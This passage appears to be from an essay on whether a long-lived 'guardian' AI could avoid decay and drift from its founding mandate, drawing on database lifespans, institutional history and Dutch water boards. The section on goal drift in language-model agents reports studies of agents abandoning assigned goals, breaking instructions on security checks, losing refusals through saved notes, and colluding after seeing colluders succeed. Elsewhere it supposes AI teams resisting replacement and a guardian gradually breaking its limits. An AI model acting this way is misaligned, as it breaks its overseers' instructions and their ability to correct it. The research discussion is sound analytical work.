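A guardian would be a digital system, so the fate of other digital systems may be a closer comparison than the fall of Rome. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* (Dowding, Dunne and colleagues, 2026) covers 118 databases of fossils and related geological records, dating from the 1970s to 2024, all run by scientific communities and freely available. It measures each database's lifespan from its first scientific publication to its last update or related article. Nearly half became inactive within five years, fewer than 15% lasted ten years, and 5% lasted more than 15. The paper's summary gives a less severe figure, with about 85% lasting less than 15 years.

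Those figures imply a risk of roughly 13% to 20% a year, two or three times that of listed companies. The study excluded databases run by government bodies, which may have steadier funding. It also counted databases that were still online as inactive if nobody had updated them or published about them. Some of the databases were only meant for a short project.

The risk of a database ending peaked at 5, 15 and 25 years. Large research grants often last five years, so Dowding and colleagues link the losses to the end of funding. The first peak is the most convincing, because only about six databases lasted beyond 15 years. One long-lived database of plankton fossils had funding in only 16 of the years since 1990 and depended on a single expert. A cyberattack on the Berlin museum that hosted it cut off access, and Dowding and colleagues blame the weak safeguards on a lack of money and technical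 staff. Copies that researchers had stored elsewhere are helping to restore the database.

Databases that lasted more than 20 years usually had dedicated volunteers or a large community that contributed data, or had merged with other databases. Neotoma, which covers the fossil record of recent ecosystems, is absorbing 34 smaller databases. Replacing its data would cost an estimated $1.5 billion or more, but it still relies on grants.

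Most of these databases seem to have ended because people stopped paying for their upkeep, not because they became too complex to maintain. A guardian that controlled its own power stations and factories could avoid this. But its founders might want to keep control of its budget so that they could shut it down. A political dispute over money could then end it as easily as a lost grant ends a database.

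### Starting again from scratch

A superintelligence might be able to prevent rot in ways that human programmers can't. It could read all of its own code and remember why it made each change, which would remove one of Parnas's two causes. It could also design a complete replacement for itself whenever the old design became too tangled. Hanson thinks people who imagine an eternal superintelligence haven't given enough thought to rot, but his evidence comes from systems that humans had to understand and repair.

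A complete redesign could also change the guardian's goal by accident. An old system contains many small corrections from past cases, and a cleaner design might leave out one that looked like clutter but mattered. The guardian could compare the decisions of the old and new versions, but only in situations that had already happened or that someone had thought of.

The guardian AI would therefore have to balance the risk of redesigning against the risk of growing rigid. Suppose each redesign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the goal, and the yearly risk of a fatal failure from rigidity is zero just after a redesign and then rises by 0.0001 percentage points every year. The table shows the results if nothing else can go wrong.

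| Time between redesigns | Average yearly risk | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.011% | 35% |
| 45 years | 0.0045% | 64% |
| 500 years | 0.025% | 8% |
| No redesigns | keeps rising | about 2 in 10^22 |

If r is the risk of each redesign and a is the yearly rise in the risk from rigidity, the best interval between redesigns is √(2r/a) and the lowest average risk is √(2ra). Here the best interval is about 45 years. Because of the square root, making each redesign 100 times safer would reduce the total risk only tenfold. That would raise the chance of lasting 10,000 years to about 96%, but the guardian would have to redesign itself every four or five years. The values of r and a used here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

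### A simple core or internal competition

The guardian's makers could instead keep its central rules short and never change them. On the podcast, Hanson says that software for calculating with matrices, which are grids of numbers, can still work after decades because the definition of a matrix doesn't change. Callard broadens the idea by suggesting that everyone agree to stop changing, so that institutions have less to adapt to. Hanson objects that outsiders who kept developing would eventually overwhelm such a society. A singleton has no outsiders on Earth, so his objection is much weaker against a guardian that halted technological progress everywhere.

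A guardian that allowed progress would have more trouble with a frozen core. Rules written in 1900 to prevent catastrophes would not have mentioned nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. A broader rule, such as a ban on any weapon that could kill millions, would have covered both, but someone would still have had to decide which new technologies counted. Those decisions would accumulate and could become convoluted even if the core never changed. Perfect copies of the core would protect it from accidental damage, but they wouldn't help anyone apply it to something new.

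Internal competition could supply the replacements that a world government can't get from outside. Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that governments often use competition at smaller scales. A guardian might have several teams of AI systems design defences against the same simulated attack, then replace the team that did worst. But the judge would face no competition, and if it became rigid, it would choose rigid designs. The teams might also get better at winning simulations than at stopping real attacks, and losing teams might resist being replaced.

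Competition also wouldn't ensure that the guardian pursued the right goal. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world government that uses betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve a set goal. If that goal were to please its residents and stay in power as long as possible, the government might suppress every rival while civilisation shrank comfortably towards extinction.

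### How much of this applies to a guardian

Hanson offers one exception to rot in nature. Species that can live in many environments seem to stay adaptable over very long periods. He thinks this continually takes a lot of resources, because otherwise evolution would have produced individual animals that don't age. If complex systems can avoid rot by devoting enough resources to it, a guardian with most of the world's resources could probably do so. Without rivals, it could put a lot into its own maintenance and not be outcompeted, but it would also face no competitive pressure to do enough.

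The guardian's makers would have to insist on this maintenance from the start and give someone a way to check it. The checkers could measure how many parts of the guardian each routine change affected, as Eick and colleagues did with the telephone software, and treat a steady rise as a warning before anything failed. However, humans checking a superintelligence might not understand the changes they were measuring.

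The risk also depends heavily on the guardian's job. An AI nanny that froze technology would have relatively little to adapt to, so this kind of decay might add very little to its total risk. The night watchman, by contrast, would have to keep up with everyone else's inventions indefinitely. A forecaster should therefore keep some of the empires' internal risk in an estimate for the night watchman, even if its AI staff are perfectly loyal.

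## Drift away from the founding purpose

An institution that adapts well can still end up doing a different job from the one its founders gave it. For a guardian AI, this mandate drift would count as failure, and it could be harder to notice than a collapse because the institution would survive.

### How human institutions drift

The sociologist Robert Merton described one cause of this drift in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. An office that has to treat thousands of cases alike trains its staff to follow rules reliably and promotes the ones who do. Eventually the staff see following the rules as the job, even where a rule defeats its own purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. American officials refused him citizenship because he hadn't lived in the United States for five continuous years, having spent part of that time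 in Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition.

Training could have a similar effect on a guardian AI. Its makers couldn't reward it for each catastrophe that didn't happen, so they would have to reward something they could count, such as simulated attacks stopped. The guardian might then learn to aim for a high count rather than for preventing catastrophes.

Philip Selznick found a different cause at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) explains that the agency avoided local opposition by running its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges. These had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions so that they won't threaten it. The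 TVA got the support it needed, but its farm officials then sided with their new partners against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. The officials also helped reverse the TVA's policy of keeping a strip of public land around its reservoirs.

A guardian that needed governments to cooperate could make the same bargain. It might get inspectors into most of a country's laboratories by agreeing to leave a few military ones alone. Each deal could reduce the total risk at the time, but together the deals could leave the most dangerous laboratories unwatched.

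People can also change an institution's purpose by reinterpreting its founding text. In Article 9 of its 1947 constitution, Japan renounces war and promises never to maintain land, sea or air forces. Japan has had Self-Defense Forces since 1954, and its governments have argued that the article allows the minimum needed for self-defence. In 2014 the cabinet decided that this could include helping to defend an ally under attack. Nobody has amended the constitution, so it is a great success judged by its lifespan, but the Japanese still argue about whether the purpose of Article 9 has survived. A guardian AI with a mandate to use the minimum necessary force could go through a similar series of reinterpretations, each fairly close to the one before.

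Success can also leave an institution without a purpose. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known as the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. By 1958 polio was disappearing, but the foundation still had a large network of volunteers, and its leaders turned to birth defects. This was probably good for the world. A guardian AI that had made itself unnecessary would be more worrying, because it would still have enough power to overrule everyone. It ought to retire, but people who benefited from its protection might prefer to find it new dangers to guard against.

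### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies already write documents meant to bind them in the future. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. In the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, about two years and five months later, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge.

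Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory trials finished. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

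Competition was another reason. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, a company that paused alone would let others who might be less careful take the lead.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up the part of the policy that mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He added that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

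Anthropic's public log of the policy contains changes that could count as drift. In 2024 the company reported finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed the definition of the insiders its level 3 security had to stop, and activated the level 3 safeguards the same month. Other changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.1 added a threshold for weapons development, and version 3.2 gave an oversight trust the power to approve outside reviewers.

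Anthropic issued eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, or one revision every four to five months. The documents that describe how AI models should behave have changed too. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024 and revised it several times in 2025, and Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution for Claude in January 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when people are still learning how a technology works. But if a guardian's makers revised its mandate every four to five months, they would make over 100 revisions in fifty years, and each one could move the guardian away from its original purpose.

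It isn't clear that dropping the pledge was mandate drift. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it could say that the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk and that pausing was only a means. It also remained free to pause. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training later that year, after several incidents with rogue AI agents and an open letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees. But a pledge to pause is most useful when the company would rather not pause, and Anthropic is no longer bound to do so in that case.

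The competitive pressure on Anthropic would not affect a singleton, but it would affect the companies that build one. It could lead them to weaken a guardian's mandate before the guardian took power, and the guardian might then preserve the weakened version.

### Keeping the goal intact

In their report for Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues explain how an AI institution could avoid drift. The first step is to store the goal as digital data and keep several copies. If random damage changes one copy, a majority vote among the copies corrects it. The table shows how quickly the chance of error falls as copies are added, if each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has an independent 1% chance of being wrong.

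| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | about 1 in 2 billion |

Error-correcting codes can protect data better than plain copying by adding extra bits from which a computer can work out what the damaged ones were. The noisy-channel theorem shows that, for long enough messages, such codes can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes while increasing storage by only a fixed factor.

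A guardian would also have to compute without errors, which is harder because one wrong result can spoil everything that follows. The simplest solution is to split a computation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. With n machines, the chance of a wrong answer falls roughly as e^(−cn), where c depends on how reliable each machine is. If a computation has w operations and the expected number of errors has to stay below some small number δ, then

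w × e^(−cn) = δ, so n = ln(w/δ)/c

The number of machines per operation therefore grows only with the logarithm of w, and the total work grows as w log w. To go from a billion operations to a billion billion, a guardian would need at most about twice as many machines for each operation.

This assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre would destroy every bit in it at once, so the institution would also need its widely scattered copies. This part of the argument is convincing. Scribes copying a sacred book by hand had no comparable protection against errors, and a guardian could probably read its original mandate perfectly after a million years.

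### Judging new cases

Japan's governments also had the exact text of Article 9, but they still had to interpret it. To help with interpretation, Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds along with the text. The founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI system until it understood what they meant, and then save a copy. Human brains might eventually be stored the same way. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start the saved copy afresh, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could also run many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them debate.

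The systems doing the everyday work would aim to do whatever these judges would recommend. The institution would often reset them to a state it had already tested. Systems that needed a long memory for their job would work under supervisors who had seen less and so had less chance to drift. If some systems drifted at random, a majority vote would cancel out their errors.

Going back to the original judges would be an improvement on human practice. If inspectors compared each year's rulings only with the previous year's, and accepted any change affecting at most 1% of cases, then after a century every kind of case could have a different outcome without the guardian ever failing an inspection. An inspector who could still consult the founders would notice the drift much sooner.

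Finnveden and colleagues concede, however, that error correction can protect stored data and make sure that programs run correctly, but can't prevent changes that come from correctly processing new experience. A guardian has to learn about new technologies and threats. If its values are spread through all its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, then learning might change them. The concepts in its mandate could also shift. A guardian told to protect human life would have to decide what that meant if people began copying their minds onto computers, and its stored data would contain no errors whichever way it decided.

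They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. One sign of drift they suggest is that the judges' rulings depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. Another is that a less-informed copy, after hearing an accurate summary of what a better-informed copy wants, is sure that doing it would break a rule.

The second test could also reject good decisions. If a judge from 1700 were told that surgeons now take hearts out of dead people and put them into living ones, it might be quite sure that someone had broken a rule. The more the world changed, the more a judge would have to learn before it could judge well, and the less it would resemble the judge the founders had saved.

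When the judges couldn't agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe option that wasn't the best, and keep its systems away from the argument that had caused the trouble. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology. This would prevent drift by making the institution like Merton's officials, who follow the rule without asking what it is for. A guardian might also have no safe option. If someone invented a technology that could either cause or stop a pandemic, allowing it and banning it could both end in disaster.

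Majority votes have a similar weakness. If 101 judges each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if a misleading new argument gives each of them a 60% chance of error, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, which is worse than asking a single judge.

### Replies to the lock-in argument

Holden Karnofsky had used an earlier version of the argument, based on informal notes by Riedel, in a series of essays about why this century might be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he called it one of the two weakest points of the series. He thought technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, including death, the turnover of generations and rulers' limited control, but was least likely to remove competition between societies.

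Robin Hanson had made this objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias. As Karnofsky reports it, Hanson expected military and economic competition to continue and to fill the world with beings that spent nearly all their time working, because beings that worked less couldn't keep up. They would keep only the purposes that helped them compete. Karnofsky replied that competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack.

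A guardian that had become a singleton would already have overcome this objection, at least on Earth. Karnofsky also argued that a society that hasn't locked in its values can still do so later, after which it may never change again. So a guardian might drift from its founders' purpose for a century and then make itself permanent, with its error correction protecting whatever goal it had by then.

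Later forum discussion has focused on how an AI system holds its goals. One reader pointed out that if a system's goals were completely separate from the rest of its thinking, its makers could store them in a protected file and wouldn't need the judges, resets and supervisors. One of the report's authors agreed that most of these safeguards would then be unnecessary. Nobody knows how to build such a system, and current language models don't work that way. Other writers accept that digital goals could last indefinitely and are more worried about bad ones lasting. They propose forced restarts, or a system designed to wear out after a set time. An expiry date might suit a guardian with a fifty-year term, but a superintelligence able to modify itself could remove it.

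### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well current AI agents keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but no direct order to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that the model put into stocks that fit its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

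When the instructions simply stated the goal of making profits, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was emissions. Adding a few sentences telling the model to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

A second test was closer to what happened at the TVA, where a means of achieving the goal began to change the goal. The models had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and then return to the original goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal even after 64. The models drifted more through inaction than through action, often buying the right new stocks but failing to sell the old ones.

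Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they filled that phase with examples of nonsense replies, drift increased with the number of examples. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

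Newer models resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with a stronger instruction and found almost no drift in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several continued in the same direction, and others identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. A new version of a guardian would also inherit its predecessor's records and unfinished plans, so makers who tested it only with a clean history could miss inherited drift.

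An AI system can also drift from its instructions when they conflict with its own values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row and ran each experiment ten times. In one experiment, the instructions were to make a payment program fast by skipping repeated security checks, while comments in the code gave arguments for keeping the checks. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. It drifted little when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The other two models mostly obeyed in both versions.

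Many people would prefer a program with the security checks. But a guardian's mandate would limit what it could do for the sake of safety, for example by forbidding it to read private messages. A system that cared strongly about preventing disasters might gradually break those limits and see each violation as part of its job. Saebo and colleagues also warn that an attacker could exploit such values by inventing a security problem.

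*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of the limit that Finnveden and colleagues concede. In the study, a coding agent worked through software problems and saved notes on strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before it had any notes to 54.4% with them. Nobody had altered the underlying model, so a check for damaged data would have found nothing wrong. Deleting the notes would presumably have restored the agent's caution, but it would also have erased what the agent had learned.

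These experiments don't give a yearly rate of drift for a guardian, because they lasted only dozens of steps and most of them tested goals given in instructions, which may be easier to change than goals instilled by training. They do cast doubt on the assumption that a guardian's judges would make independent mistakes. In one experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), several agents that had at first refused to collude began colluding after seeing colluders succeed, and by the third round every agent was colluding. A guardian's judges would therefore need to reach their first verdicts separately, before seeing one another's votes.

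## Dutch water boards and other flood-defence institutions

Flood-defence bodies have drifted less than most institutions, and some have done the same job for more than 700 years. They also have a standing duty to prevent a specified harm, which makes them more like a guardian AI than abbeys or companies are. The Dutch water boards are the best-known examples. More than half of the Netherlands would be under water without its dikes, dunes and pumps, according to *The Dutch water authority model* (Havekes, Koster and colleagues, 2017), a booklet that the boards published about themselves. About ten million people live in that area.

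### How a water board works

A water board is a regional government that deals almost entirely with water. Its borders follow river basins and rings of dikes instead of provincial boundaries, so the people inside depend on the same defences. It makes its own bye-laws and can punish anyone who digs or builds on a dike without permission. It also collects its own tax, so spending on dikes doesn't compete with spending on schools and hospitals.

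Rijnland, the board for the area around Leiden, is often described as the oldest. It is older than its usual founding date of 1255, which appears in wat doet de boer/en's unsigned online profile, *Hoogheemraadschap van Rijnland*. In a charter that year, Count Willem II promised not to interfere with Rijnland's water management unless its *heemraden*, the men who ran it, agreed, according to the summary in Oud Leiden's *Hoogheemraadschap Rijnland*, a catalogue of the board's medieval records. The heemraden must already have been in office, but the charter doesn't show how much older the board is.

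An early rule from 1330, also in the Oud Leiden catalogue, required a dike along the Old Rhine to be five feet high and five feet wide. Landholders originally maintained the dikes themselves, each on a separate stretch. A drawing from 1789 still shows numbered posts along a river dike, marking where one person's duty ended and the next began. The drawing appears in van Tielhof (2023), *Discussies over zes eeuwen waterbeheer en samenleving*, a reply to reviewers of her history of Dutch water management.

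The heemraden and their chairman, the dike reeve, inspected the dike and fined landholders who had neglected their section of it. A landholder who couldn't keep up with the work could stick a spade in the dike and leave. Whoever pulled out the spade took over his land and his duty to maintain that section.

Over several centuries, most areas replaced this system with hired workers and a land tax. Van Tielhof considers this perhaps the biggest change in six hundred years of Dutch water management. The tax still follows the principle of "interest, pay, say", under which the groups that benefit from the work pay for it and help to run it. In 2017 Rijnland's governing board had 21 members elected by residents and nine reserved seats: four for farmland, four for businesses and one for nature areas. Since the 2023 elections, Dutch boards have had only four reserved seats each, two for farmland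 and two for nature.

The boards aren't fully independent. The Crown appoints the chair, the province can overturn a board's decisions, and the national government can give boards instructions.

### Why the boards lasted

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements had in common and the failed ones mostly lacked. Dutch scholars later used her work to explain and defend the water boards, which fit the principles well.

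| Ostrom's principle | What the water boards had |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A ring of dikes or a drainage basin |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Duties and taxes based on land |
| A say for the people the rules affect | Meetings of landholders, later elections |
| Monitoring | Regular dike inspections |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Fines at first, loss of the land at worst |
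| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The boards' own courts, until the nineteenth century |
| Outside authorities that respect the right to organise | The count's promise of 1255 |
| Small units within larger ones | Polder boards under regional boards |

But the boards didn't always keep to these principles. Van Tielhof found that ordinary farmers lost much of their influence after the Middle Ages, especially in the larger boards. Landholders' meetings, once held at the sluice, the mill or the parish church, often moved to a town hall, which suited landowners who lived in the city, and new rules kept out people with little land. These boards survived anyway, so broad participation can't have been essential.

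Economic inequality may have affected how well the water boards did their job. *Economic inequality and institutional adaptation in response to flood hazards* (Van Bavel, Curtis and Soens, 2018) compares three regions of the Low Countries between 1250 and 1800. In the river area of Guelders, nobles and monasteries owned about four fifths of the land. Between 1440 and 1520 they leased most of it to family farmers, who did part of the dike work themselves. Only five floods from broken dikes appear in the records from those 80 years, and none did lasting harm.

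After 1520, a few large tenants pushed out many of the family farmers. The landowners now made the decisions with profit in mind. They invested in drainage mills, which made the land more productive, and neglected the dikes. The area had ten serious floods in the next 40 years, four times the earlier rate.

In coastal Flanders, flood defence depended on whether the people paying for it could afford it, as well as whether they lived behind the dikes. Between 1350 and 1425, local peasants still owned more than half the land. The Black Death had made labour expensive, and low food prices left the peasants little money for taxes, yet the boards kept hiring workers instead of letting people contribute labour. By about 1550, landlords who lived elsewhere owned 60 to 70% of the land and had been cutting spending on flood defence for a century. Floods were frequent, but few took land permanently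 except during a civil war, and peacetime losses were smaller than in the earlier period.

Van Bavel and colleagues conclude that people tended to reform their water boards only when floods directly hurt those with wealth and power, and that danger alone wasn't enough. The study covers just three regions, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. Still, a guardian AI could face the same problem. If its most powerful supporters could shelter from the catastrophes it was meant to prevent, they would have less reason to maintain it.

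### Floods that the boards failed to stop

Old accounts often exaggerate the deaths in medieval floods. Athimon and Maanan (2018) repeat figures of more than 100,000 deaths for floods in 1421 and 1446, and over 400,000 for 1570. But van Bavel and colleagues say only a few floods around the North Sea have ever killed more than 1,000 people. According to *Resilient societies, vulnerable people* (Soens 2018), the deadliest, at Christmas 1717, killed more than 10,000.

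Even with the lower numbers, some failures were permanent. The flood of November 1421 submerged the Grote Waard, a large area of farmland near Dordrecht, and part of it is now a freshwater wetland. In Flanders, officials estimated in 1408 that the sea and drifting sand had taken 3,025 hectares of one stretch of coast. A list of the oldest surviving water boards leaves out those whose land disappeared.

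Coastal economies usually recovered from floods. Soens used tithes, the share of the harvest that farmers owed the church, to follow grain production in the Flemish village of Heist from 1284 to 1793. Floods probably reduced the tithes in eleven of those years, but only three episodes had effects that lasted more than a year. Wars did far more lasting damage. A guardian AI's failure could be much worse than any of these floods, because there might be nobody outside the disaster area to rebuild.

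The 1717 flood killed more than 2,000 people in the province of Groningen. Van Tielhof mainly blames outdated rules. Farmers in the coastal villages still had to maintain the sea dikes themselves, although the land behind the dikes had changed and they now protected much of the province. People inland had good reason to resist paying for a dike that their ancestors hadn't needed. She rejects the view that the main cause was the loss of salt marshes that used to absorb the waves.

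### The flood of 1953

The south-west of the country still had a similar problem more than two centuries later. Most boards there were small, and those on the coast often paid for sea dikes that also protected polders further inland, some of which contributed nothing. Mostert (2016), in *Between arguments, interests and expertise*, describes how many boards couldn't afford specialist staff or even proper maintenance. Landowners resisted mergers partly because land with low dike taxes had cost them more to buy.

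On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm broke the dikes in about 150 places. The sea flooded 136,000 hectares and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The national government took over the repairs and paid for them, telling parliament that the water boards lacked the money and technical staff to do the work. Some members replied that many of the dikes the state maintained had also failed, so the small boards can't have been the whole problem.

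Poor maintenance was only part of the problem. Many of the dikes were too low, and water that ran over the top washed away the landward slope. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the state water agency, had been warning about low dikes since the 1930s. Inspectors could check that a dike was in good condition and met its required height, but this helped little if the required height was too low. Because the dikes had held in ordinary storms for years, people were wrongly confident that they would hold in an extreme one.

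The government appointed a Delta Committee that February to work out how to prevent another disaster. The committee recommended that defences along the most heavily populated part of the coast be able to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years, which it had to estimate from less than a century of measurements. The state also built dams across several estuaries, and by the end of the 1960s it had agreed to pay the full cost of strengthening the other sea defences.

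### From 2,670 boards to 21

Mergers reduced the number of water boards from about 2,670 just before the flood to about 800 by 1974, 153 by 1988 and 21 by 2017. For example, three local boards from the thirteenth century are now part of one large board, Rivierenland, according to the history page of the Kinderdijk windmill site.

If every merger counts as a death, the boards disappeared at about 7.6% a year, slightly faster than the listed companies that Daepp and colleagues studied. But the system hasn't failed for 73 years if only a flood on the scale of 1953 counts as a failure. People who live behind the dikes care much more about floods than about whether a merged board is still the same institution.

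The boards kept their basic task, their water-based borders, their separate tax and the link between paying and having a say in decisions. They lost their courts, the landholders' labour and much of their connection with farming. They also took on sewage treatment. According to Mostert, no board did this before 1950, but by 2014 the charge for it brought in 48% of the boards' tax income.

The water boards have also survived several attempts to abolish them. Before the 2010 election, most Dutch parties wanted to abolish or at least reconsider the boards. In 2012 a new government planned to merge them into large regions that would replace the provinces. By March 2014 it had decided against merging them with the provincial governments, as Sikkema reported in *The water system is fragile* (2014).

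The boards' defenders could point to a good record, but Mostert thinks vested interests also helped the boards survive. Farmland owners paid 6% of the boards' taxes and had 12% of the seats reserved for them. Farmers also won seats in other categories. Many advisory committees included water-board experts, who knew the subject best but often had personal ties to the boards. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called Dutch water management a "global reference" in a report that the boards' association had helped commission. An old institution may therefore owe part of its long life to people who benefit from it, which makes its age weaker evidence that it works.

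### Higher standards and less attention

Dutch flood standards are now much stricter than in 1953. Since 2017 the legal goal has been that by 2050 nobody living behind a main dike faces more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. To meet the new standards, the boards and the state plan to strengthen 1,500 kilometres of dikes, according to Havekes and colleagues. The boards manage 3,600 kilometres of main defences, so a large share of these defences fell short of the new standards even though they had held for decades.

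The long period without a disaster is only weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of a major flood were as high as 4% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 73 years without one. Engineers therefore have to rely on calculations and tests. In some tests, they have built full-size dikes and made them collapse to see how it happens.

Public attention to the water boards has faded. Mostert reports that most residents didn't know what a water board does, and that turnout in board elections was usually 20 to 25%. In 2008 it passed 30% only in Zeeland, the province the 1953 flood hit hardest. Overall turnout rose to about 44% in 2015, when the government held the board elections on the same day as the provincial ones. Some defenders of the boards argued that low turnout was a good sign, since people would vote if something were badly wrong. That argument holds only if people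 can see the problem before the dike breaks. After a century of safety under a guardian AI, voters might be just as uninterested in supervising it.

### Commissions of sewers and the Venetian water magistracy

In medieval England, the Crown appointed temporary commissions to inspect sea walls and coordinate repairs. Soens describes how Barking Abbey spent heavily on repairs after serious floods in the 1370s on its marshes near the Thames estuary. The Crown helped with tax exemptions and commissions. In the 1380s the abbey gave up on large parts of the marsh and developed fisheries there instead. This made sense for the abbey, but many of its tenants lost their livelihoods.

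A law of the early 1530s gave England's commissions of sewers (a sewer was then any drainage channel) wider powers to tax landholders and order repairs. As in the Netherlands, people argued about who should pay. When storm surges broke the banks at Drypool, near Hull, in the winter of 1646–47, they disagreed about how far from the water the duty to contribute should extend. In 1930 parliament replaced most of the commissions with new drainage authorities.

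Venice set up a water magistracy in 1501 to protect its lagoon, largely by keeping rivers from filling it with silt. The Venetian Republic fell in 1797, and Italy created a new magistracy under the old name in 1907. It later supervised the private consortium building MOSE, a set of movable barriers against high tides. In June 2014 police arrested dozens of people in a corruption investigation into the project. Prosecutors accused two former heads of the magistracy of taking money from the consortium. The government abolished the magistracy that month and gave its duties to a regional public-works office. The barriers first protected the city from a high tide in October 2020.

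People still had flood defence after these bodies ended, because the state could give the job to somebody else. The Dutch boards also sometimes needed outside help to settle disputes. Van Tielhof found that officials of the Burgundian and Habsburg rulers were better at pushing rival landowners into lasting compromises than the later, decentralised Dutch Republic. In 1751, a dispute between four villages over a local dike ended in a night-time fight in which a man died. A guardian AI that was a singleton would have no higher authority to settle its internal disputes or give its work to a replacement.

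### Small tests and large ones

High water gave the boards frequent feedback. If a board faces five high waters a year and its chance of holding back each one has fallen to 90%, it will have a flood after two years on average. At the same success rate, a guardian that faced one attack every 50 years, as in the earlier example, would go 500 years on average before failing. A board's failure would also usually flood only a limited area, and hundreds of other boards could learn from it.

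Frequent tests kept the boards competent at routine work, such as finding leaks and running pumps. The 1953 flood showed that this isn't enough, because ordinary storms can't reveal whether a dike is high enough for an extreme one. A guardian would have to prepare for extreme events with very little experience of them.

A guardian AI could simulate attacks far more often than real ones occurred, much as engineers deliberately make test dikes collapse. But human attackers and rival AI systems, unlike the sea, would look for weaknesses the simulations had missed. People would need to design some of the tests themselves and keep them secret from the guardian, which would be difficult if it was watching for anyone planning an attack.

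A guardian could get practice from smaller problems, such as ordinary disease outbreaks and cyberattacks. The staff who maintain Dutch sea dikes work for organisations that also drain fields and manage canals every day, so they can discover a broken pump or an incompetent colleague before a great storm. A night watchman's narrow mandate would give a guardian less power over everyday life, but also less practice. Its founders could give it some routine work that human agencies could take back if it did badly.

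## Guarding nuclear waste for ten thousand years

Nobody alive today will find out whether an institution can guard nuclear waste for as long as the waste is dangerous. Plutonium-239, one of the main hazards in waste from making nuclear weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three quarters of it will remain after 10,000 years. Governments have had to decide how long they can expect guards to protect the waste, and American regulators settled on 100 years.

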